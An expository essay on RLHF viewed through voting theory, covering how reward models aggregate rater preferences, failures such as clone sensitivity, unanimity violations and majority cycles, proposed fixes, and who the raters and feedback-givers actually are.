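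Choosing B may be reasonable, since no rater ranks it last. Borda scoring tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable, and Halpern and colleagues note the common complaint that it rewards bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate. Whether B is the better choice depends on how much the 60% of raters who prefer A gain from it, which rankings do not record. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case where this gain is large. One option is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, a second is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the others, and a third is worth 2 to everyone. The first option has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 and 2) and wins a majority against each rival, but the fitted reward model ranks the second option above it.

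### Hidden context and the Pell Grant

Siththaranjan and colleagues trace these failures to hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include, most obviously, the rater's identity, but also the date, momentary lapses of judgement, and the rater's instructions, if some raters were asked to look for helpful answers and others for harmless ones. The reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the answer, so it has to give one score to an answer that different people value differently.

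Their main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to American colleges. The company trains it on feedback from its customers. One question is whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This makes the answers slightly better for the majority but keeps low-income students from learning how they could afford college.

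Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a customer base that is 80% high-income but put no figures on the gains and losses. Suppose that the information costs each high-income student 0.1 in utility, because it wastes a little time, and gives each low-income student 1. Including it changes average utility by

0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 1 = +0.12

so the average student is better off with it. But if everyone votes for the option they prefer, the information wins only 20% of the comparisons. The fitted difference in reward is ln(0.2/0.8), about −1.39. From an even start, the trained chatbot includes the information 20% of the time at κ = 1 and about 1.5% of the time at κ = 3.

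The raters in this example represent the chatbot's users perfectly, so the company would get the same result if it surveyed every customer. The problem is the voting rule, which gives each comparison equal weight whether the person choosing stands to lose a few seconds or a college education.

The calculation assumes that people always choose the option they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. If they choose more randomly between options they value about equally, their comparisons partly reflect how strong their preferences are. With β = 1, the high-income students in the example would reject the information only 52% of the time, and it would win about 53% of all comparisons. The welfare RLHF loses through its voting rule, which theorists measure as distortion, therefore depends partly on how consistently people choose the option they value more.

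If people always choose the option they value more, no algorithm can recover an option's average value from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical populations that choose between a and b, where a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so it is better than a on average. In the second, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so it is worse on average. Both populations split 50–50 between a and b, so the developer can't tell them apart.

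If the disagreements amount to independent noise that affects every answer in the same way, Borda and average utility agree under mild conditions on the noise, so the fit ranks the answers by average utility. Standard practice rests on a similar assumption, which may be reasonable for questions such as which of two summaries is more accurate. The assumption fails when one answer matters a great deal to a few people and another matters slightly to everyone.

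A second theorem shows where the difference comes from. An answer's Borda score is its average percentile in the raters' rankings of the options. Average utility uses the raters' actual utilities, while Borda compresses the extreme ones. In the Pell Grant case, this compression hurts the people with the most to gain. But as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and Borda offers some protection by limiting their influence.

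### How majority labels change the rule

Some developers collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems do this and treat the minority votes as noise. The fit then uses shares of 0 or 1, so an answer's total wins equal the number of rivals it beats by majority vote. Ranking options by that number is another established voting method, the Copeland rule.

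In the A, B, C profile, A beats both B and C, B beats only C, and C beats neither. The reward model now ranks A first, so a seemingly routine cleaning of the data has changed the winner. In the 23-ballot profile described earlier, where the majorities form a cycle, each answer beats one other, so all three get the same score.

Majority labels also don't record the size of the majority. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 100% prefer B to C, both comparisons are labeled the same way. In the Pell Grant example, the preferences of the 20% who need the information are missing from the training data. Every remaining label favors the same option, so the fitted gap between the two options' scores grows without limit unless training penalizes large scores.

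Developers could apply some other voting rules to the same data, but not all of them. Suppose one rater ranks three answers B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Every pair is tied, and B and C have one first place each. If the rankings were A, B, C and C, B, A, every pair would still be tied, but A and C would have the first places. Developers therefore cannot tell from pairwise shares alone which answer has the most first places. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points for each position on a ballot, only Borda and rescaled versions of it can work from these shares alone. Some rules outside that family, such as Copeland, can too.

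### How optimisation amplifies majorities

The reward model ranks the answers, and the next stage of training decides how often the lower-ranked ones still appear. For two answers, the outcome follows from the formula for the trained model:

trained odds = reference odds × (vote odds)^κ

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a case where 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. If training maximises reward with no penalty for leaving the reference model, the trained model always gives the majority's answer. With the penalty, it sometimes gives the minority's answer, but rarely when κ is large, as in the earlier 60–40 example. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time at κ = 100. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case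 preference collapse, in which a minority's preference has virtually no effect on what the model writes.

The penalty creates another problem by pulling the result towards a reference model that nobody voted on. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the first of two answers, but when the reference model gives one of the two, it gives the first only 1% of the time. At κ = 1, the trained model still gives the first answer just 1.5% of the time, and κ would have to exceed 11 before that answer became the more common one. A κ that large would nearly eliminate the minority's answer on prompts with the same split where the reference model started out even, so no single value of κ avoids both problems.

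Xiao and colleagues compared the reference model's probabilities for two answers to each prompt, using two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One answer was often vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra word makes a text less probable. This somewhat weakens the evidence for collapse, because two wordings of the same opinion can differ enormously in probability, so a large gap between two texts doesn't necessarily mean that the model favors one opinion.

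Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the trained model reproduces the shares implied by the reward model. Applying the bonus to every possible string of text made OPT-1.3B write nonsense. Restricting it to answers that are plausible under the reference model fixed this. Compared with standard training, the restricted version reduced the researchers' measure of mismatch between the trained model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

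Giving each answer as often as raters prefer it is a debatable goal. If 60% of users want the first answer and the rest want the second, a model that gives the first to a random 60% of users and the second to the others satisfies only 52% of them. Always giving the first answer would satisfy 60%. Variety helps when people ask for several ideas or can ask again, but a minority usually gains more from a model that can predict which answer each user wants.

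Current chatbots repeat themselves a great deal on questions where people's tastes differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 language models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times per question. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Yet when 25 people judged the same pair of answers to such a question, they often disagreed about which was better. Preference collapse would produce this pattern, but so could overlapping training data, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

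### Learning a range of values for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to make hidden context visible by changing what the reward model outputs. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of possible utilities in place of a single score. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the predicted share of raters who prefer a to b is

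P(a ≻ b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A wide distribution pulls the predicted shares towards one half. An answer that wins about half its comparisons against strong and weak rivals alike therefore gets a large s, which signals that people disagree about it. A second version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utility values and does not assume a bell curve. In both, the spread represents disagreement, so it need not shrink as the data grow.

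The researchers tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In the original data, the type of prompt usually revealed which standard applied. To make the standard hidden context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models on the mixed labels and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm, each pair with one safe and one harmful answer.

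An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher about a quarter of the time. A model trained only on harmlessness labels rarely did, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. Distributional models that compared answers by average utility scored the harmful answer higher nearly a third of the time. Results improved with a more cautious rule that scores each answer by the first percentile of its predicted utility distribution, which is close to the lowest utility the model predicts. Under this rule, the better of the two models scored the harmful answer higher about half as often as the ordinary model, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower.

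The method also detected the mixing without data on which labels concerned helpfulness and which concerned harmlessness. In the bell-curve version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in utility when all labels concerned helpfulness and 77% when all concerned harmlessness, but only 53% for the mixture. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that raters are applying different standards. The experiment tested only reward models, and the researchers had deliberately sharpened the conflict, so it does not show how a chatbot trained this way would behave.

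A cautious rule protects people from answers they would strongly dislike, but it doesn't protect every minority. Suppose that leaving out the Pell Grant information is worth 0 to everyone. The worst result of including it is then −0.1, so a cautious rule leaves it out, and the low-income students again don't get it. The distributions may also be impossible to learn, because with only two options, an 80–20 split fits both a small gap in value with little disagreement and a large gap with a lot of disagreement.

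Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that separate distributions don't record who dislikes what. If half the raters dislike the first step of a plan and half dislike the second, the distributions are the same whether the burden is shared or falls twice on the same people. They say this matters little for a single chatbot answer but a lot for a system that takes a series of actions. Their method learns a set of reward functions, each meant to represent a group with consistent preferences. It starts with many candidate functions and goes through the recorded comparisons in random order, discarding the candidates that get each comparison wrong unless all the remaining candidates do. Different orders favour different groups, so repeating the process with small random changes builds up a varied set.

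On the same test of harmful answers, the average of this set of reward functions scored the harmful answer higher less than a fifth of the time, without added caution. With caution, the result was close to that of the best distributional model. In a simulation with two groups of raters, the method recovered both groups' preferences without data on which rater belonged to which group. The developer must still decide which reward function to use for each person, or how to combine them when one answer has to serve everybody.

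Standard reward models still have trouble when people's tastes differ. Jiang and colleagues found that the models' scores tracked human ratings less well when answers were similar in overall quality but divided the raters.

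## Which conditions of fair aggregation does RLHF break?

A reward model ranks answers roughly by Borda score, so RLHF has the Borda count's known weaknesses. Unlike the Borda count, it can also go against a unanimous preference, because a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. Voting theorists say that a rule with such a weakness breaks a condition, which is a simple requirement that a fair rule would seem to meet. Some of these failures are plain errors, while others result from defensible choices.

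### Clones

A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a near-copy of an option leaves the outcome unchanged. Without this condition, whoever writes the ballot can change the winner by adding near-copies, even if voters' preferences stay the same. The condition resembles Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives but is easier to defend, because a near-copy adds almost no information about what voters want.

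The failure appears in the earlier profile, in which 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Suppose C is a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. If raters compare only A and B, A wins by 60 to 40. Adding C, which every rater ranks below B, raises B's Borda score from 0.4 to 0.7 while A's stays at 0.6, so B comes first.

This example works only if raters notice that C is worse. B overtakes A only if more than 80% of them choose B over its paraphrase, so A stays ahead if they split evenly. But copies that raters cannot tell apart can also change the result. Suppose C is instead a different answer, so that B rightly leads, and the language model also writes three more versions of A, all equally good. Each version of A then scores 0.54 and B scores 0.52, because B is now compared with four versions of A and loses to each.

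Language models routinely produce such copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model mostly gives a few kinds of answer to a prompt, so a sample of its answers contains many wordings of the same content. The number of wordings of each answer depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people like.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the condition to reward models. They require that when a new answer is close enough to an existing one, the two get nearly the same score and no other score changes by more than a small amount. This is stricter than the classical condition, which protects only the winner. They prove that the standard fit violates it, and propose a weighted loss that satisfies it:

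Loss(r) = −Σ w(y) · w(y′) · P(y ≻ y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)²

The second term is a penalty that keeps the scores finite. The weight w(y) measures how unusual an answer y is. To compute it, the developer represents answers as points in a space and finds the fraction of that space that is closer to y than to any other answer in the data. If the space is a square with answers at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last answer is added at (0.9, 1), the copy and the original have a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights of the other two answers fall to 0.34 and 0.24, so the copy adds little to that corner's influence.

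The guarantee assumes that raters value nearly identical answers nearly equally and choose between them almost at random. The paraphrase example breaks this assumption if every rater prefers B to C. If A gets half the weight and B and C get a quarter each, B still wins by 0.575 to 0.55. With the same weights, but with raters split evenly between B and C, A correctly wins by 0.55 to 0.45.

The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity. Halpern and colleagues observe that the developer no longer has to find duplicates but must instead specify when two answers count as close. A measure based on shared vocabulary might treat "take the medicine" and "do not take the medicine" as close and give both less weight, although raters would care a great deal about the difference.

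Procaccia and colleagues tested both losses on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance scored highest on the original data, but those about art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the average scores barely changed. The researchers built the data to show the problem and drew no conclusion about how common it is in practice.

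### Unanimity

Unanimity requires the reward model to score one answer above another if every rater prefers it. Every standard voting rule, including the Borda count, meets this condition, so RLHF would too if developers could set each answer's score separately. In practice, one set of parameters produces all the scores, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the reward model can then violate unanimity.

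They study reward models that compute a weighted sum of an answer's features. A developer can build one by removing the last layer of a trained language model, using the remaining network's outputs as features, and fitting one weight per feature. Their proof uses an example with two features, which we can think of as length and humour, measured relative to a plain short answer. In the example, 60% of raters like length and humour equally. The other 40% like short answers and don't care about humour.

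| Answer | Length | Humour | Order for the 60% | Order for the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 | 1st | 3rd | 0.54 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 2nd | 2nd | 0.27 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 3rd | 1st | 0 |

The two groups disagree about every pair, and each pair splits 60 to 40, so the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. Length alone can produce that spacing. The fitted model therefore gives length a weight of 0.27 and humour a weight of zero, even though most raters like humour and nobody dislikes it.

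Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each answer, which barely changes the fitted weights. For example, the copy of F can be 0.01 shorter and 0.02 funnier. Everyone prefers this copy to F, the 60% because the extra humour outweighs the lost length and the 40% because it is shorter. But the lost length affects the reward model's score more than the extra humour does, so the copy scores lower than F.

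The developer can raise the copy's score only by putting more weight on humour, which also changes the scores of D and E and worsens the fit on the disputed pairs. If each answer had a separate score, the developer could raise the copy's score alone. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the weights to a limited budget. The weights cannot all be large, because large gaps in score worsen the fit where raters disagree. Pairs that are common, or whose features differ a lot, have the most influence on the weights, while a unanimous preference between two similar answers has very little.

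Misranking two nearly identical answers would matter little to raters, but the model applies the same weights to new answers, which can differ by more. Every rater would prefer an answer one unit shorter and two units funnier than F, yet the model would score it 0.27 lower than F.

The result covers the Bradley–Terry fit and most other convex losses. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail when the reward model is more flexible, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer, any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. Counterexamples must be larger for more flexible models. For polynomials of degree d, the proof uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 112 for degree 10. These proofs show that failures exist, but not how often a commercial reward model scores a unanimously preferred answer below the alternative.

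Training on majority labels doesn't solve the problem for weighted sums. Ge and colleagues prove that any method that fits a weighted sum using only the winner of each majority vote must sometimes violate unanimity. They propose a version of the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority votes they win. Their version allows only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It returns the majority's ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and a weighted sum can produce it. The drawback is that it replaces the usual training procedure with a search over rankings.

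Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training but change the data. For weighted sums, they prove under idealised assumptions that unanimity holds, even for pairs that raters never saw, if the compared pairs differ in every direction equally often and always by the same distance. In the example above, D, E and F never differ in humour alone. A few comparisons between answers of equal length would have given humour a positive weight. Real answers are never spread this evenly, but developers could choose or reweight pairs to get closer.

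Unanimous preferences are rare among many raters, so the requirement to respect them matters more when a developer trains on a few written principles, as in constitutional AI. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. A reward model that violates the requirement can then give a higher reward to an answer that is less helpful and more toxic than another.

### Majorities and cycles

A rule is Condorcet consistent if it picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the full ranking formed by the majority votes on all pairs, whenever those votes contain no cycles. The argument for both conditions is that a majority would vote to replace any other outcome.

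RLHF violates both conditions on the A, B, C profile by putting B first. This is less clearly a fault than its violations involving clones or unanimity, because nobody ranks B last, so B may serve the whole group better.

When the majorities form a cycle, no scores can agree with all of them. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles are the only obstacle: if no pair is tied, a reward function that gets every majority right exists exactly when there is no cycle. They then ask how likely cycles are. If at least three raters rank n answers at random, then

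P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Cycles therefore become almost certain as the number of answers grows. The result also holds when some answers are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed bounds.

The number of raters matters much less. With three answers and three raters who rank at random, 12 of the 216 possible profiles (5.6%) contain a cycle. With an unlimited number of such raters, the share rises only to about 8.8%. If some answers are more popular than others, adding raters makes cycles rarer. In the model that Liu and colleagues use, a rater prefers answer i to answer j with probability λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ measures popularity. With enough raters, the majority prefers the more popular answer in every pair, so there are no cycles.

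The theorem is thus mainly about small panels that judge many answers. RLHF data often have this form, but a cycle among three raters may be due to the choice of raters, so it is weak evidence that the population's preferences are cyclic. Liu and colleagues note, however, that researchers have also found cycles in real voting data.

Preferences can also contain a cycle that doesn't affect the best answer. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers in which one beats each of the others with 51% to 53% of the vote, while the other three form a cycle. A reward model could still rank the winner first. But such winners become rare as the number of answers grows. With three raters and n answers, the chance that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Liu and colleagues take this as a reason to train directly on pairwise preferences, an approach that leads to maximal lotteries.

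### Does one rater per comparison solve the problem?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF succeeds despite violating so many conditions partly because of how its data is usually collected. They assume that exactly one rater judges each pair of answers, since a second label would double the cost. The reward model then ranks answers by how many others they beat, just as it does with majority labels. It therefore ranks an answer first if that answer wins all its comparisons, and if the recorded choices form a complete ranking, it returns that ranking.

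The proof is correct, but its "majority" for each pair is the one person who judged it. If the developer assigns each of the three pairs in the A, B, C profile to a different random rater, A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4, since everyone prefers it to C. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three answers tie. So the reward model ranks A, the true Condorcet winner, first less often than B. If the same conflict comes up on many similar prompts, a reward model with shared parameters will tend to average the single labels, which brings back the Borda ranking.

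The theorem also requires a label for every pair of answers to a prompt and a separate score for each answer. Many public datasets contain only two answers per prompt, so the conditions rule nothing out. OpenAI's procedure for an early instruction-following model, which Xiao and colleagues quote, had raters rank between four and nine answers. If one person ranks them all, no cycle can arise, but the majority ranking is just that person's opinion. Training on majority labels satisfies Condorcet consistency if scores can vary freely, because the Copeland rule then applies to real majorities. Xiao and colleagues recommend this training wherever a pair has more than one label.

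Collecting one label per pair also undermines unanimity. If the labels comparing three answers to a prompt form a cycle, each pair has a unanimous winner because only one person voted on it, yet all three answers get the same score. Xiao and colleagues do not consider this critical. They also call RLHF's agreement with the majority conditions "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets. A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that raters broadly agree on many of the tasks where it works well, so most voting rules pick the same answer.

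### Choosing the rule through the loss function

Developers who want a different voting rule can change the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) gives one loss for the Copeland rule and another for the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements. On the A, B, C profile, the Kemeny rule returns the majority ranking A, B, C. On the 23 ballots that form a cycle, it puts B first.

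For a comparison in which the rater chose y⁺ over y⁻, the Kemeny loss is

σ(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) / τ)

where τ is a small positive number. When τ is close to zero, this is about 1 if the scores contradict the rater and about 0 if they agree, so the total counts contradictions. The Bradley–Terry loss, in contrast, keeps growing as a wrong gap widens, which is why lopsided votes weigh so heavily in it. An and colleagues prove that as τ shrinks towards zero, the best fit approaches a Kemeny ranking, or the nearest thing to one that the reward model can express.

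The new loss is harder to train with. Its slope is almost zero when the model ranks a pair badly wrong, as well as when it ranks a pair clearly right, so gradient descent gets little signal from the worst mistakes. Finding a Kemeny ranking is also computationally hard in general, and using a smooth loss doesn't remove that difficulty.

The evidence for the Copeland loss is weaker. An and colleagues prove that it favours the majority's choice when fitted to a single pair, but not that fitting all pairs together ranks answers by majority wins. The loss also penalises large gaps between scores, and if this penalty is strong, the gaps stay so small that the scores that minimise the loss follow the Borda ranking again. In simulations with five to nine options, the Copeland loss usually found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable, and the Kemeny loss came much closer to the Kemeny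 ranking than the standard loss did. Each option had its own score in these simulations, so they do not test what happens when a neural network shares parameters across answers.

### Does a more detailed reward model help?

No loss function can make one set of scores agree with a cycle. But a reward model can fail to capture the cycle, because it first converts each answer into a list of features, called a representation, and gives answers with identical features identical scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. Embedding loss is the error from treating different answers as the same, and agreement cost is the error from the remaining conflict that no set of scores could fit.

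Their example has three answers in a cycle, each beating the next with two-thirds of the vote. If the representation cannot distinguish the first answer from the third, the model wrongly predicts an even split between them. If it can distinguish all three, its scores still cannot match the votes. The score gaps around any loop must add up to zero, but matching the votes would require a gap of log 2 at each step, or about 2.08 in total. The best fit has the same overall error in both cases, because the more detailed representation moves the error from embedding loss to agreement cost.

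Dong and colleagues tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot answers. As the representation became more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which they take as evidence that the richest representation can be a bad choice. This conclusion seems too strong, because a representation that keeps all the old distinctions and adds new ones can reproduce every score the coarser one allowed. Its lowest possible error therefore cannot be higher, so any rise in total error must come from how the scores were fitted.

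The split still helps developers diagnose a reward model. Better features can reduce high embedding loss, but high agreement cost comes from disagreement among raters, which a larger network won't change. Coarse features help by merging paraphrases, which limits the influence of clones. But they also merge answers that only a minority of raters would tell apart, which removes the minority's objection from the scores.

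### Which failures matter most

Sensitivity to clones probably matters most in practice. It can change the ranking even when preferences are ordinary, if a language model words some answers in more ways than others, and no rater would defend the result. Developers can check for it by adding paraphrases to their data, retraining, and seeing whether the order of the other answers changes.

Unanimity failures, in which the reward model contradicts a preference that all raters share, are the next concern. They are always errors, but the known examples are carefully constructed, and large reward models may rarely make them on the pairs they trained on. The risk is higher for new answers and for models trained on a few principles. Developers can check for them easily by setting aside pairs on which all raters agreed and counting how many the reward model gets wrong.

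Violations of the majority conditions are probably more common than unanimity failures but less serious, because a majority's favourite is sometimes the worse choice for the group. Whether to follow the majority is a value judgment, which developers currently make by default when they choose a loss function or decide how to clean their labels. Cycles matter least. A large set of answers will almost always contain one, but it may involve near-ties among answers that the chatbot would seldom give.

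## Who gives the feedback, and whom do they represent?

Voting theory usually takes the list of voters as given. But even a rule that met every condition discussed so far would combine only the preferences of the people who supplied the clicks or comparisons, and they may differ from the people affected by the result. A poor match between the two groups can reverse the outcome under any rule, though even a perfect match isn't enough, as the Pell Grant example showed.

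A preference can be missing from the data, or nearly so, for four reasons:

- Nobody asked. The developer recruited only English speakers, for example, or the person affected never uses the product.
- The person did not answer. They saw the thumbs-up button or the comment box and left it alone.
- Other people answered far more often. The log holds one click from this person and a hundred from somebody else.
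- No option fitted. The rater wanted an answer, or a way of reacting, that the screen did not offer.

These gaps need different remedies. Wider recruitment reaches people who were never asked, and counting people instead of clicks limits the influence of those who click constantly. Neither remedy helps a rater who disliked every answer on the screen. Silence is probably the hardest gap to correct, because the opinion the developer wants to learn may be the reason people keep quiet.

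### A few users give most of the reactions

On social platforms, some people give far more feedback than others. Pew Research Center (2019) linked survey responses to the accounts of American Twitter users and found that the most active 10% wrote 80% of the tweets. According to Adweek, the median user in that group liked 70 posts a month, compared with one for the median user among the rest. Hindman, Lubin and Davis studied 52 million Facebook users and found that the top 3% produced 52% of all likes, shares, reactions and comments, as reported in The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook*.

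By these Facebook figures, the average heavy user reacted about 35 times as often as the average other user. Suppose that 80% of heavy users and 40% of everyone else prefer one kind of post, A, to another kind, B, and that people react only to the kind they prefer. A then gets 61% of the reactions, although only 41% of people prefer it. A platform can correct for this fairly easily, since it knows which account each reaction came from and can give every account the same total weight.

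That correction does nothing for people who never react. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) found that most people who commented on news articles posted only one or two comments. The study left out readers who never comment, so it probably understates how unequal participation is.

Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, studied whether this inequality lasts, using datasets of up to about 100 million posts from X, YouTube and Gab, a loosely moderated social network. For short windows of time, they counted each author's posts and took the median number of likes and comments per post. They then computed a Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has nearly everything. They applied the index to the logarithms of the counts to limit the influence of a few authors with very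 high counts. The index was still close to 1 in many cases, and it changed little over time. For likes and comments, the index can be that high on a log scale only if most authors' typical post gets no response.

The study measures who receives likes, not who gives them, so it doesn't show whose preferences the likes record. A few authors could receive most of the likes on a platform where nearly everyone gives them. Pecile and colleagues conclude that the inequality is structural and resists surface-level interventions, but they observed the platforms without testing any interventions.

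Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment*, tested the effects of payment and appeals to good behaviour. They recruited 520 Americans, randomly assigned them to conditions in six private Reddit communities, and asked them to discuss 20 political issues. According to a summary from the German science news service idw, paying people brought more of them into the discussion but reduced inequality in participation only moderately. Appeals to good behaviour had little effect, though these communities were already mostly polite.

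### Who comments and who keeps quiet

Unequal participation would matter less if active and silent users wanted the same things. Pew Research Center found that frequent and infrequent tweeters differed only modestly in many attitudes, although the frequent tweeters were much more likely to be women and tweeted more about politics.

A Facebook study by Donati and Song (2026) found larger differences. They worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to run ads on subjects such as voting rights and criminal justice. The ads reached about 135,000 users and drew roughly 1,500 comments. About 0.8% of the users reached in progressive areas commented, compared with about 1.3% in conservative areas, where the comments were also more often negative and offensive. Men were much more likely than women to comment. Women were more likely to respond silently, for example with a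 like, and these responses tended to be positive. Counting comments would therefore make this audience look more hostile than counting likes would.

The comparison is between areas, so it does not show the politics of individual commenters. It also covers only one organisation, a progressive one. A conservative organisation's ads might draw more critics from progressive areas, in which case no fixed correction would work for every post. The sex of the most active users also varies, since the heaviest tweeters in the Pew data were mostly women, while the most prolific users in the Reddit experiment tended to be men.

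Some people stay silent because they think few others share their opinion. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of twelve political communities on Reddit about contentious topics and received 439 responses. Of the people who believed their opinion was in the minority, 72.1% stayed silent. This group was half as likely to post as those who believed they were in the majority. *Silence and Noise* (2026) likewise found that users were more likely to stay silent if they perceived less support for their view, and also if the community was larger or they seldom posted.

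Doing nothing is also hard to interpret. A user who scrolls past a post may be bored, busy or content, or may find no button for what they think. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) sorts signals by how much effort they take and how clear they are, among other things. Clicks and likes are effortless but ambiguous. Answers to a long survey are clear but take a lot of work, so the signals that are easiest to interpret will often come from the fewest people.

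### The people who rated language models

Developers of language models can choose their raters, and at first they chose small teams. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the team behind InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, which supply such workers. Only 19 answered a voluntary survey about their background. Three quarters of these were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. The raters for OpenAI's earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be White and American.

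Before hiring raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI tested how often candidates agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers. It aimed for at least 75% agreement. Such a test screens out careless workers, but also careful ones who see things differently from the researchers. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled unclear cases in a chat room, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were partly training the model on their own preferences. Even after screening, the raters agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. Most comparisons were labeled by only one rater, so it was impossible to tell from the data where raters disagreed.

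Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original team did, which suggests that the results carried over to other hired raters. The team's make-up may also have mattered less because most of the prompts were practical requests, and no more than about 11% in any of the datasets asked for opinions. A rater's nationality, for example, probably matters less for judging a summary than for judging advice about abortion.

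PRISM, a public dataset, concentrates on the contested questions. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including British and American samples matched to census data on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants described their background and values, then held 8,011 conversations with language models. They chose the subjects, but the instructions steered many of the conversations towards values or controversies. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The sample is still limited to English speakers on Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and leans White, Western and educated.

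Because PRISM links each rating to the rater's profile, Kirk and colleagues could test how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They drew panels at random from the British and American samples, selected the model each panel rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the whole sample and particular groups within it. Some panels were representative, with 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 White people, or 100 people aged 45 or over.

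Smaller panels were more likely to choose a worse model. In the American sample, panels of 100 men chose worse models for the population than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 White people seemed to do better than representative ones for the population as a whole, but left non-White participants worse off. No panel could have chosen a model that pleased everyone, since even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among the answers shown. The experiment only covers choosing among finished models, and training a model on each panel's ratings might give different results.

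### Answers too alike to reveal disagreement

A diverse panel of raters is of limited use if every answer it sees expresses the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the language model offers only secular answers, raters can't express a preference for a religious one. Giving religious raters more weight doesn't help, because they are still choosing between two secular answers.

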